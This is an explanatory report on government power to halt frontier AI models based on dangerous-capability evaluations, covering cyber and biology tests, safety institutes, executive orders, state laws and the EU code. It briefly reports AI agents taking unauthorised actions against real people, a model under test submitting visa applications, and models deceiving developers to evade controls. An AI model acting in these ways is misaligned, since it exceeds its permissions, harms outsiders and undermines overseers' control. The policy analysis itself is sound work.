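# Government power to halt AI development on the strength of dangerous-capability evaluations

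## What dangerous-capability evaluations and AI safety institutes are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a company's computers. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release. Since 2023, governments have also run their own through bodies known as AI safety institutes. Neither the companies' testers nor the institutes can order a company to stop building or selling a model. In 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked two models made by the developer Anthropic. This made it a practical question whether someone in government should be able to give such an order based on test results.

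### What the tests measure

Most testing relevant to mass harm covers four areas: biology, cyber operations, autonomy and AI research. Evaluators combine several methods because no single test is conclusive. *Our First Year*, an account of the British institute by its then leaders, Ilott and Leung, describes automated benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick assessment. In red-teaming, specialists in a threat probe the model through realistic scenarios. An uplift study resembles a clinical trial. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure how much the AI helped them.

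In biology, the worry is that a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. The system card (the technical document a developer publishes with a new model) that Anthropic issued for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 covers expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests. Anthropic judges the results against two thresholds. CB-1 concerns making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns making new ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because its weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce human experts. Such findings depend heavily on judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the public evidence on the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case on CB-2 rested on the model's shortcomings in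 red-teaming, for instance in strategic judgement and in generating expert-level ideas.

Autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without a person's help, matters for misuse and for AI research, since a model that could do the work of a laboratory's own scientists might speed up the arrival of even more capable models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, but did not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR said it would need harder tasks to set an upper limit by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

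Evaluators who don't have enough hard tasks have to rely on the developer for evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used evidence from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days of access. An evaluation report on AI research is therefore more like an auditor's opinion of a company's records than a laboratory measurement.

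### One evaluation, from task to judgement

Cyber operations show most clearly how evaluators turn a score into a statement about risk. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. At the harder levels, they let each model use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and averaged the results of five runs. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

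Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires many in sequence. So the institute had built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on the technology that runs industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

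The institute concluded only that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access to them. It would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes the scores look too alarming. But the test's limit of 100 million tokens may have held the scores down, because performance was still climbing when the model reached it, and an attacker with more money could let it run longer. The report therefore gives a minister a minimum estimate of the model's ability against weakly defended targets, but no firm estimate for well-defended ones.

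The institute ended by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. It made no recommendation about whether Anthropic should release the model.

The findings were also soon outdated. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that cyber capability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then improved even faster than that, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

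### Capability, safeguards and risk

Scores like these measure capability, meaning what a model can do when nobody is trying to restrain it. UK AISI explained in its *Incident Report* that it tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Ordinary customers use a product with safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and account checks that a developer adds to stop misuse.

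Anthropic's releases of June 2026 show how much a model's capabilities can differ from the danger it poses once released. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, had some of those filters removed. A capability test of the underlying model would give the same result for both and would be a poor guide to the danger of either.

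Risk is the likelihood and scale of actual harm. It depends on capability, safeguards, who has access, whether anyone intends harm, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. It also depends on the model's own conduct. UK AISI wrote its incident report because, in July 2026, agents it was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, without any misuse by a customer.

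A government could base a halt on a finding about a model's safeguards, its capabilities or the risk it poses, and the choice affects what would end the halt. If the problem is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, the developer can repair the filter and ask to resume. If officials object to the capability itself, perhaps because thieves might steal the model weights (the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model), better filters will not resolve the objection. If the halt is based on risk, officials need evidence about attackers and defences that tests of a model cannot provide.

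### The stages at which a government could act

A model passes through four stages relevant to a halt order. The first is training, when the developer spends weeks or months computing the model's weights. Developers save versions as they go, and evaluators can test these, though an early version may not show what the finished model can do. An order at this stage would stop the training run.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff use the model, often to build its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review that the company carries out before it deploys a model internally. For misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from outside use than from its own use. A government that could act only from release onward would therefore be unable to intervene during the stage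 that Anthropic considers riskier for misalignment.

This stage can last for weeks. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. An outside evaluator therefore had findings about a working model almost seven weeks before the public could use it.

In a limited release, only chosen users get access to a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November 2026 anyone could use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. A government order at this stage might cut the list of users or prevent the developer from releasing the model to the general public.

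General release makes the model available to everyone. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off. But if the developer has published the weights, other people hold copies of the model, and an order to the developer will not stop them from using it.

### The institutes and their legal powers

The British government set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to Ilott and Leung, the institute's purpose was to measure risks that people had until then mostly argued about. It tested 16 models in its first year. Its leaders insisted that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed a model as safe. It left decisions to governments, and its tests were meant to give them "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".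 It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and had more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the UK's AI minister (Narayan, 2026).

Legally, UK AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which would have given it its own powers. Two years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) found that UK AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model and relied on developers' goodwill. That goodwill proved unreliable in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and UK AISI lost access for 17 days.

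British ministers have so far asked AI companies to hold back systems they cannot make safe, but have not ordered them to. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and the government said it would explore changes to a cybersecurity bill. The institute gave its own gravest warning in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. Its directors believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the exchange. He responded with four principles for an international conversation, including human control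 and independent verification, but announced no new power to stop a model.

The US AI Safety Institute dates from 2023 and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 but lacked direct regulatory authority, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The department's list of its tasks, which SSTI reproduced, included helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation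 and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Most of the literature still calls it CAISI.

None of the renamings gave CAISI power over a developer, and several bills that would give it a firmer legal basis would keep it a testing body. In June 2026 a House committee advanced one that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An earlier draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would have allowed a study of, among other things, what additional authority, if any, to recommend to Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) deals with the centre under a title on voluntary standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a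 much larger centre that would warn the President directly, but it too leaves the question of new legal powers to further study.

Governments built both institutes to test and advise, so an order to stop has to come from another part of government using powers it already has, or from a new law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department formally made the decision to block Anthropic's models, and CAISI, which is part of that department, was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

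### Five positions and three questions

There are broadly five positions on what should follow from a dangerous test result. Some people want an institute that tests and advises but has no power to stop a release. Others think governments should use the national-security powers they already have, such as export controls, when a model alarms them. A third group wants a new law allowing temporary emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would allow such an order only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A fourth group wants a permanent regulator with the power to withdraw models from use. The most demanding proposal is prior approval, which would require developers to get an authority's permission before training or releasing a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capability.

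People disagree on three questions about government power to halt AI development. The first is whether evaluations are strong enough evidence to justify stopping a company's work, given how much judgement it takes to infer a risk from a score. The second is whether a technical body, a minister or president, a court, or some combination should hold the power. The third is whether a halt would work, when the company may already be using the model internally or others may have its weights.

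## How evaluation results reach a government

Officials can act on a dangerous test result only if someone sends it to them or the government runs the test itself. No federal law in the United States requires developers to hand over the results of their dangerous-capability evaluations, though the US government had a rule requiring this for about fifteen months. Results reach officials through voluntary testing agreements, a presidential order, state laws and a European code of practice, each with its own timetable.

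### The compulsory rule of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. No model known at the time had used that many. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

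Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected both the training run and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government wrote standard guidance for such tests, the results had to include anything on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on a model's ability to copy itself. The duty was continuous, so it applied before a model's release and even if the company never released it.

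In September 2024 the department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule to put the reporting on a regular schedule. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it planned a qualifying training run in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A worrying result obtained just after one round of answers could therefore have taken about four months to reach the bureau, a long time when new models appear every few weeks. The Defense Production Act would have kept most of the contents confidential. Neither the order nor the proposed rule gave the department power to stop a model based on these reports.

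The bureau never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, described the order as a light-touch approach that many experts had thought too weak. Even so, the order was the only federal measure that required developers to disclose an alarming result before release.

### Voluntary testing agreements

Under voluntary agreements, government testers examine models themselves. CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI said it was to have access to major new models before and after release and give the companies feedback on safety. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), which called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

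The developer typically gives the institute access to a model before launch. The institute runs its evaluations and shares the findings with the developer, which decides whether to change its safeguards or launch date. The institute can also brief other officials and may publish some of its findings. UK AISI works the same way and can take a finding to ministers. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before Anthropic released it.

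When a government institute tests a model itself, officials learn more than they would from a company's summary, because they choose the tests and see the model's answers. But they depend on the developer to offer the model, and to offer it early enough. If the company's own staff find something alarming that the institute's tests miss, no law makes the company report it. Another government can also interrupt the arrangement, as the White House did to UK AISI in September 2026.

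CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, so its findings have a short path to someone who can act on them. British ministers have no equivalent power over a model's release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government computer systems, but Section 3 sets up a channel for the government to learn about powerful models before their release.

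The process begins with classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides how well a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

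Trump's executive order seeks 30 days of government access to frontier models before their release to trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials could have a model for more than 30 days before the public does, since trusted partners get it first. They have no claim to see a model while the company is only using it internally.

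The channel is also narrow because the designation depends on cyber capability alone. A model that was very helpful to someone making a biological weapon, but mediocre at hacking, would not become a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and help choose the trusted partners, but Section 3 of the order gives them no power to extend the 30 days, demand better safeguards or delay a release after a bad result.

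Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority departments already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls this a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. It may well be one as a matter of policy, but the text of the order left export controls untouched.

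### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework to put section 3 into practice. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited a White House official who said they had met the 1 August deadline. People expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Three days after the deadline, White House staff briefed invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details.

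The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators wrote to officials in early October about the industry's influence on the framework. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. By early December there was still no sign of a public version.

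Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported leaked details of the White House framework, which would exempt cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. The exemption does little harm if such models are far behind the frontier, but if one turns out to be dangerous, officials will have missed their only chance to order the developer to keep its weights private.

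Secrecy about the tests is easier to defend, since a published list of hacking tasks would help developers train for the test and show attackers what the government worries about. That reason does not apply to the deadlines, the grounds for designating a model or the rules on who may read a company's submission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would add expense and delay, and the delay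 matters more because the window is 30 days.

The release of GPT-5.6 shows how this channel can work, although it came before the framework was complete. OpenAI showed the government its plans and described the model's capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad release.

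The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees this as de facto licensing because the government asked, the company complied, and approval followed. It argues that the recent action against Anthropic had turned the request into an implicit threat. That is plausible, since the two events were only two weeks apart. But OpenAI agreed to the request, and a single case can't show what would have happened if it had refused. The episode does show that a voluntary report can lead to a delay even though nothing in the order provides for one. The Center does not oppose a government power to impose delays in principle, and wants Congress to create a temporary one with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

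### Auditors and incident reports

In September, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff in charge of this work enough authority to do it, submit to independent assessment, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

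According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As far as the announced terms show, the results go to the company's directors, and a government would see them only if the company chose to share them.

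Incident reports are separate from test results. They cover what a model has already done, so a developer with a frightening score and no incident would have nothing to report. The White House task force that negotiated these dates, the Super Intelligence Force, is chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first "action" followed an episode in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

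### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the main compulsory American scheme now in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or through expert-level help with a biological weapon. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish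 a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. State officials see this report when the public does, on or before the day of release. The developer may redact it to protect trade secrets or security.

Two kinds of report go directly to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. It is due every three months unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. Unlike most other channels, it covers models that may never be released to the public.

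The other is a report of a critical safety incident, due within 15 days of its discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers physical injury after a theft of weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation does not meet this definition, and in most cases neither does an intrusion into another company's computers that injures nobody.

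The Office of Emergency Services may pass what it receives to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. Neither the Office nor the Attorney General can order a developer to hold back a model.

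SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. This protection could matter when a company ignores its own staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the concerns went unheeded. No scheduled filing to a government would have included an employee's email about a weak control, since such an email is not an evaluation report.

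The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which would have been the only rule in either state to attach a direct consequence to a bad evaluation result. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

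### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. The EU AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may therefore learn of a model well before its release, but the notice need not include test results.

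The results come later, under the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The report sets out how the provider assessed the systemic risks, what the evaluation results were, what safeguards are in place and why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The provider includes reports by independent outside evaluators. The AI Office receives the text unredacted, except where national-security law requires redactions, so it can see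 much more than a reader of a Californian transparency report.

The weakness of this reporting requirement is its timing. The provider must supply the report by the time it puts the model on the EU market, which can mean the same day. If the AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the provider generally updates the report at least every six months.

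The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to send an initial report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. It must report a death within ten days, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends updates every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The AI Office can respond with questions and, through the Commission's enforcement powers, can ultimately have a model restricted or withdrawn.

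### Where one alarming result would go

Suppose a developer plans to release a model worldwide in six weeks. It has run an uplift trial and found that the model gives novices substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Staff already use the model internally, nobody has been hurt, and the developer believes it can build adequate filters in time.

Biden's order would have required the company to report the result to the Commerce Department. Today the company would not have to tell any government that week. It could reasonably leave the result out of its Californian report on internal use, because that report assesses what the company's own staff and systems might do with the model, and the danger here comes from outside customers. California and the AI Office would receive the finding when the model was released. If the company cancelled the release and kept using the model internally,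 it would not have to report the trial to either of them.

A cyber result would reach the government by a different route. If the same model had carried out an end-to-end attack on a simulated corporate network, it might qualify as a covered frontier model, and a developer that takes part in the federal framework could give the government access about a month before trusted partners received it. The company would still decide whether to take part, and if it expects a bad result to prevent a launch, it has a reason not to disclose that result.

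The agencies entitled to information are also not the ones with the power to stop a model. California's emergency office is entitled to some information about internal use but cannot stop a model. The Commerce Department has stopped two models, yet no statute entitles it to see a developer's evaluation report first. The FRONTIER Act would create federal reporting duties and a way to refer a dangerous finding for action. The last column of the table applies to the biological result described above.

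| Channel | Who sends what, and to whom | When | What the recipient may do | Must the developer report the result before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developer sends training plans, weight security and red-team results to the Commerce Department | Continuously; quarterly under the proposed rule | Ask further questions | Yes, while the order was in force |
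| CAISI agreements | Developer gives model access to CAISI | Before and after release, by agreement | Test, advise the developer, brief officials | No, though CAISI might find the problem itself |
| UK AISI agreements | Developer gives model access to UK AISI | By agreement | Test, advise the developer, brief ministers, publish | No, though UK AISI might find the problem itself |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer gives access to a covered frontier model to the federal government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Assess the model and help choose partners | No; voluntary, and designation depends on cyber capability |
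| September 2026 accord | Company reviews go to a board committee; auditors assess the company | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; no date for their findings | Review compliance inside the company | No |
| California SB 53 | Developer publishes a release report, and sends internal-use summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months; within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Pass reports to other authorities; the Attorney General can seek penalties | No; a summary is due at release |
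| New York RAISE Act | Developer publishes safety information and reports incidents to the state | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Oversee developers and seek penalties | No |
| EU code of practice | Signatory sends Model Reports and incident reports to the AI Office | By market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Ask questions; the Commission can enforce the Act | No; due by the time of release in the EU |

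## The case for an institute that tests and advises but cannot stop a release

Under the least demanding of the five positions, a government institute tests new models, tells the developer and other officials what it found, and leaves the release decision to the company. Many supporters of this position take the dangers seriously. They think early warning provides much of the benefit that a power to stop releases could, and that such a power would also cause harm.

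### Warning defenders before release

In May 2026 the White House was considering a government review of new models before release. Anthropic had recently withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, proposed a voluntary alternative. They suggested that developers give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release.

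If CAISI found that the model would expose infrastructure, governments or businesses to attack, it would immediately tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the test in the Homeland Security Act. If so, the director could use an existing federal fund to help organizations such as a county election office or a power company find their weak points and protect their networks. The developer could still release the model on schedule.

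Developers know what a model can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against it, and small charities and local governments have few staff to help them catch up. The proposal addresses this delay. It also suits a market in which rivals follow quickly. OpenAI soon had a model with cyber capabilities similar to Mythos's, so holding back Mythos alone would have given defenders only a little time, whereas repaired software gives some protection against both models.

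The plan's weak point is its legal trigger. The statute requires a specific incident, but releasing a powerful model makes many attacks more likely without indicating which will happen. Ball and Frazier think mass deployment of such a model would probably qualify, but a cautious director could read the statute more narrowly and not open the fund. The plan also covers only cyber risks. A hospital can install a security update in three weeks, but there is no comparably quick defense against a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Ball later wrote that biosecurity would need screening of synthetic DNA orders and better disease surveillance, which take far longer to build.

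Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary scheme partly because they doubted that the president could impose a compulsory one. President Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand test results, but they thought none of its powers clearly covered forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting. They also dismissed two other statutes, one on economic emergencies and one on communications. They did not mention export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic just over five weeks later.

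### Candour and access

A company has reasons to cooperate with a tester that cannot punish it. Ball and Frazier imagine that a developer releases a model that is good at hacking days before an election, and the losing side blames the model for the result. If the developer had skipped federal testing, it would have trouble defending itself. Cooperating also makes stricter requirements from Congress or the president less likely.

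Companies have given the government a good deal of access on these terms. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) reports that the agreements signed that month cover versions of models with reduced safeguards. Handing over such a version lets officials see a product at its most dangerous, so a developer would have more reason to hesitate, or to bring in its lawyers first, if the same officials could use the results to block a launch. Air-accident investigators, who cannot ground an aircraft themselves, rely on similar reasoning.

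Ball and Frazier say CISA would have to guard what it learned about a model as carefully as it guards the reports of software flaws it receives from private researchers, or companies would conclude that cooperating leads to leaks.

That condition became harder to meet in June 2026, when CAISI's parent department blocked Anthropic's models. CAISI's lack of sanctions does little to reassure a developer if a bad result can lead to an export-control order. The record of access also does not prove that companies cooperated because CAISI lacked sanctions, since they may have cooperated because they feared something worse.

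### The fear of a political choke point

The other main argument concerns what later governments would do with the power. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as a warning. In 2022 Chinese regulators began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 they extended registration to public generative AI services and added security assessments. Over time they turned the registry into a licensing system by withholding approval until a model's answers fitted official ideology.

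Loesel expects the same drift in the United States because an official who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. One administration might ask for proof that a model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would therefore keep CAISI's voluntary testing and adopt the window of a few weeks that Ball and Frazier proposed. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly predicts that an approval system would punish companies out of political favour.

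The Chinese example is weak evidence about a country whose courts can overrule the executive. American events support Loesel better. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, argued after the June shutdown that an export-control order used in this way becomes a standing tool against any company a president finds inconvenient. R Street did not propose an advisory institute instead, and its complaint reveals a gap in the case for one. The government blocked Anthropic's models without giving CAISI any new power, so even if Congress kept the institute purely advisory, the government could still use export controls to block a release.

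A voluntary scheme can also create a choke point. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues this about Executive Order 14409, which sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have early access. Officials and a few large developers could in principle agree to keep a model to themselves indefinitely, and smaller firms would have no rule to appeal to.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accept that choosing partners lets officials pick winners and losers, but they think the benefits outweigh this drawback. Without a settled process, they argue, officials would still get access to models, but through private deals, and the White House would write rules in a panic after the first serious AI-enabled attack.

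Ball had become more pessimistic by the end of June. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the supposedly voluntary programme was working as compulsory licensing, and that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to pass. He now wanted government-certified private auditors to examine each developer as a whole, including its internal use of models. He would still let national-security agencies test models, but he no longer trusted them to act as regulators. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, though he said the views were his own.

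### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI has proposed a design between voluntary testing and a power to block. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day President Trump signed his executive order, asked Congress to make CAISI's evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk of the product as deployed, then recommend changes.

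CAISI could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. Congress would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Testing models before release reveals little about those a company keeps internal, so OpenAI would add periodic assessments by CAISI-certified private organisations. These would cover internal use, security and progress towards AI systems that speed up their own development. CAISI would receive the findings and send its analysis to policymakers. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would give it one set of rules to follow.

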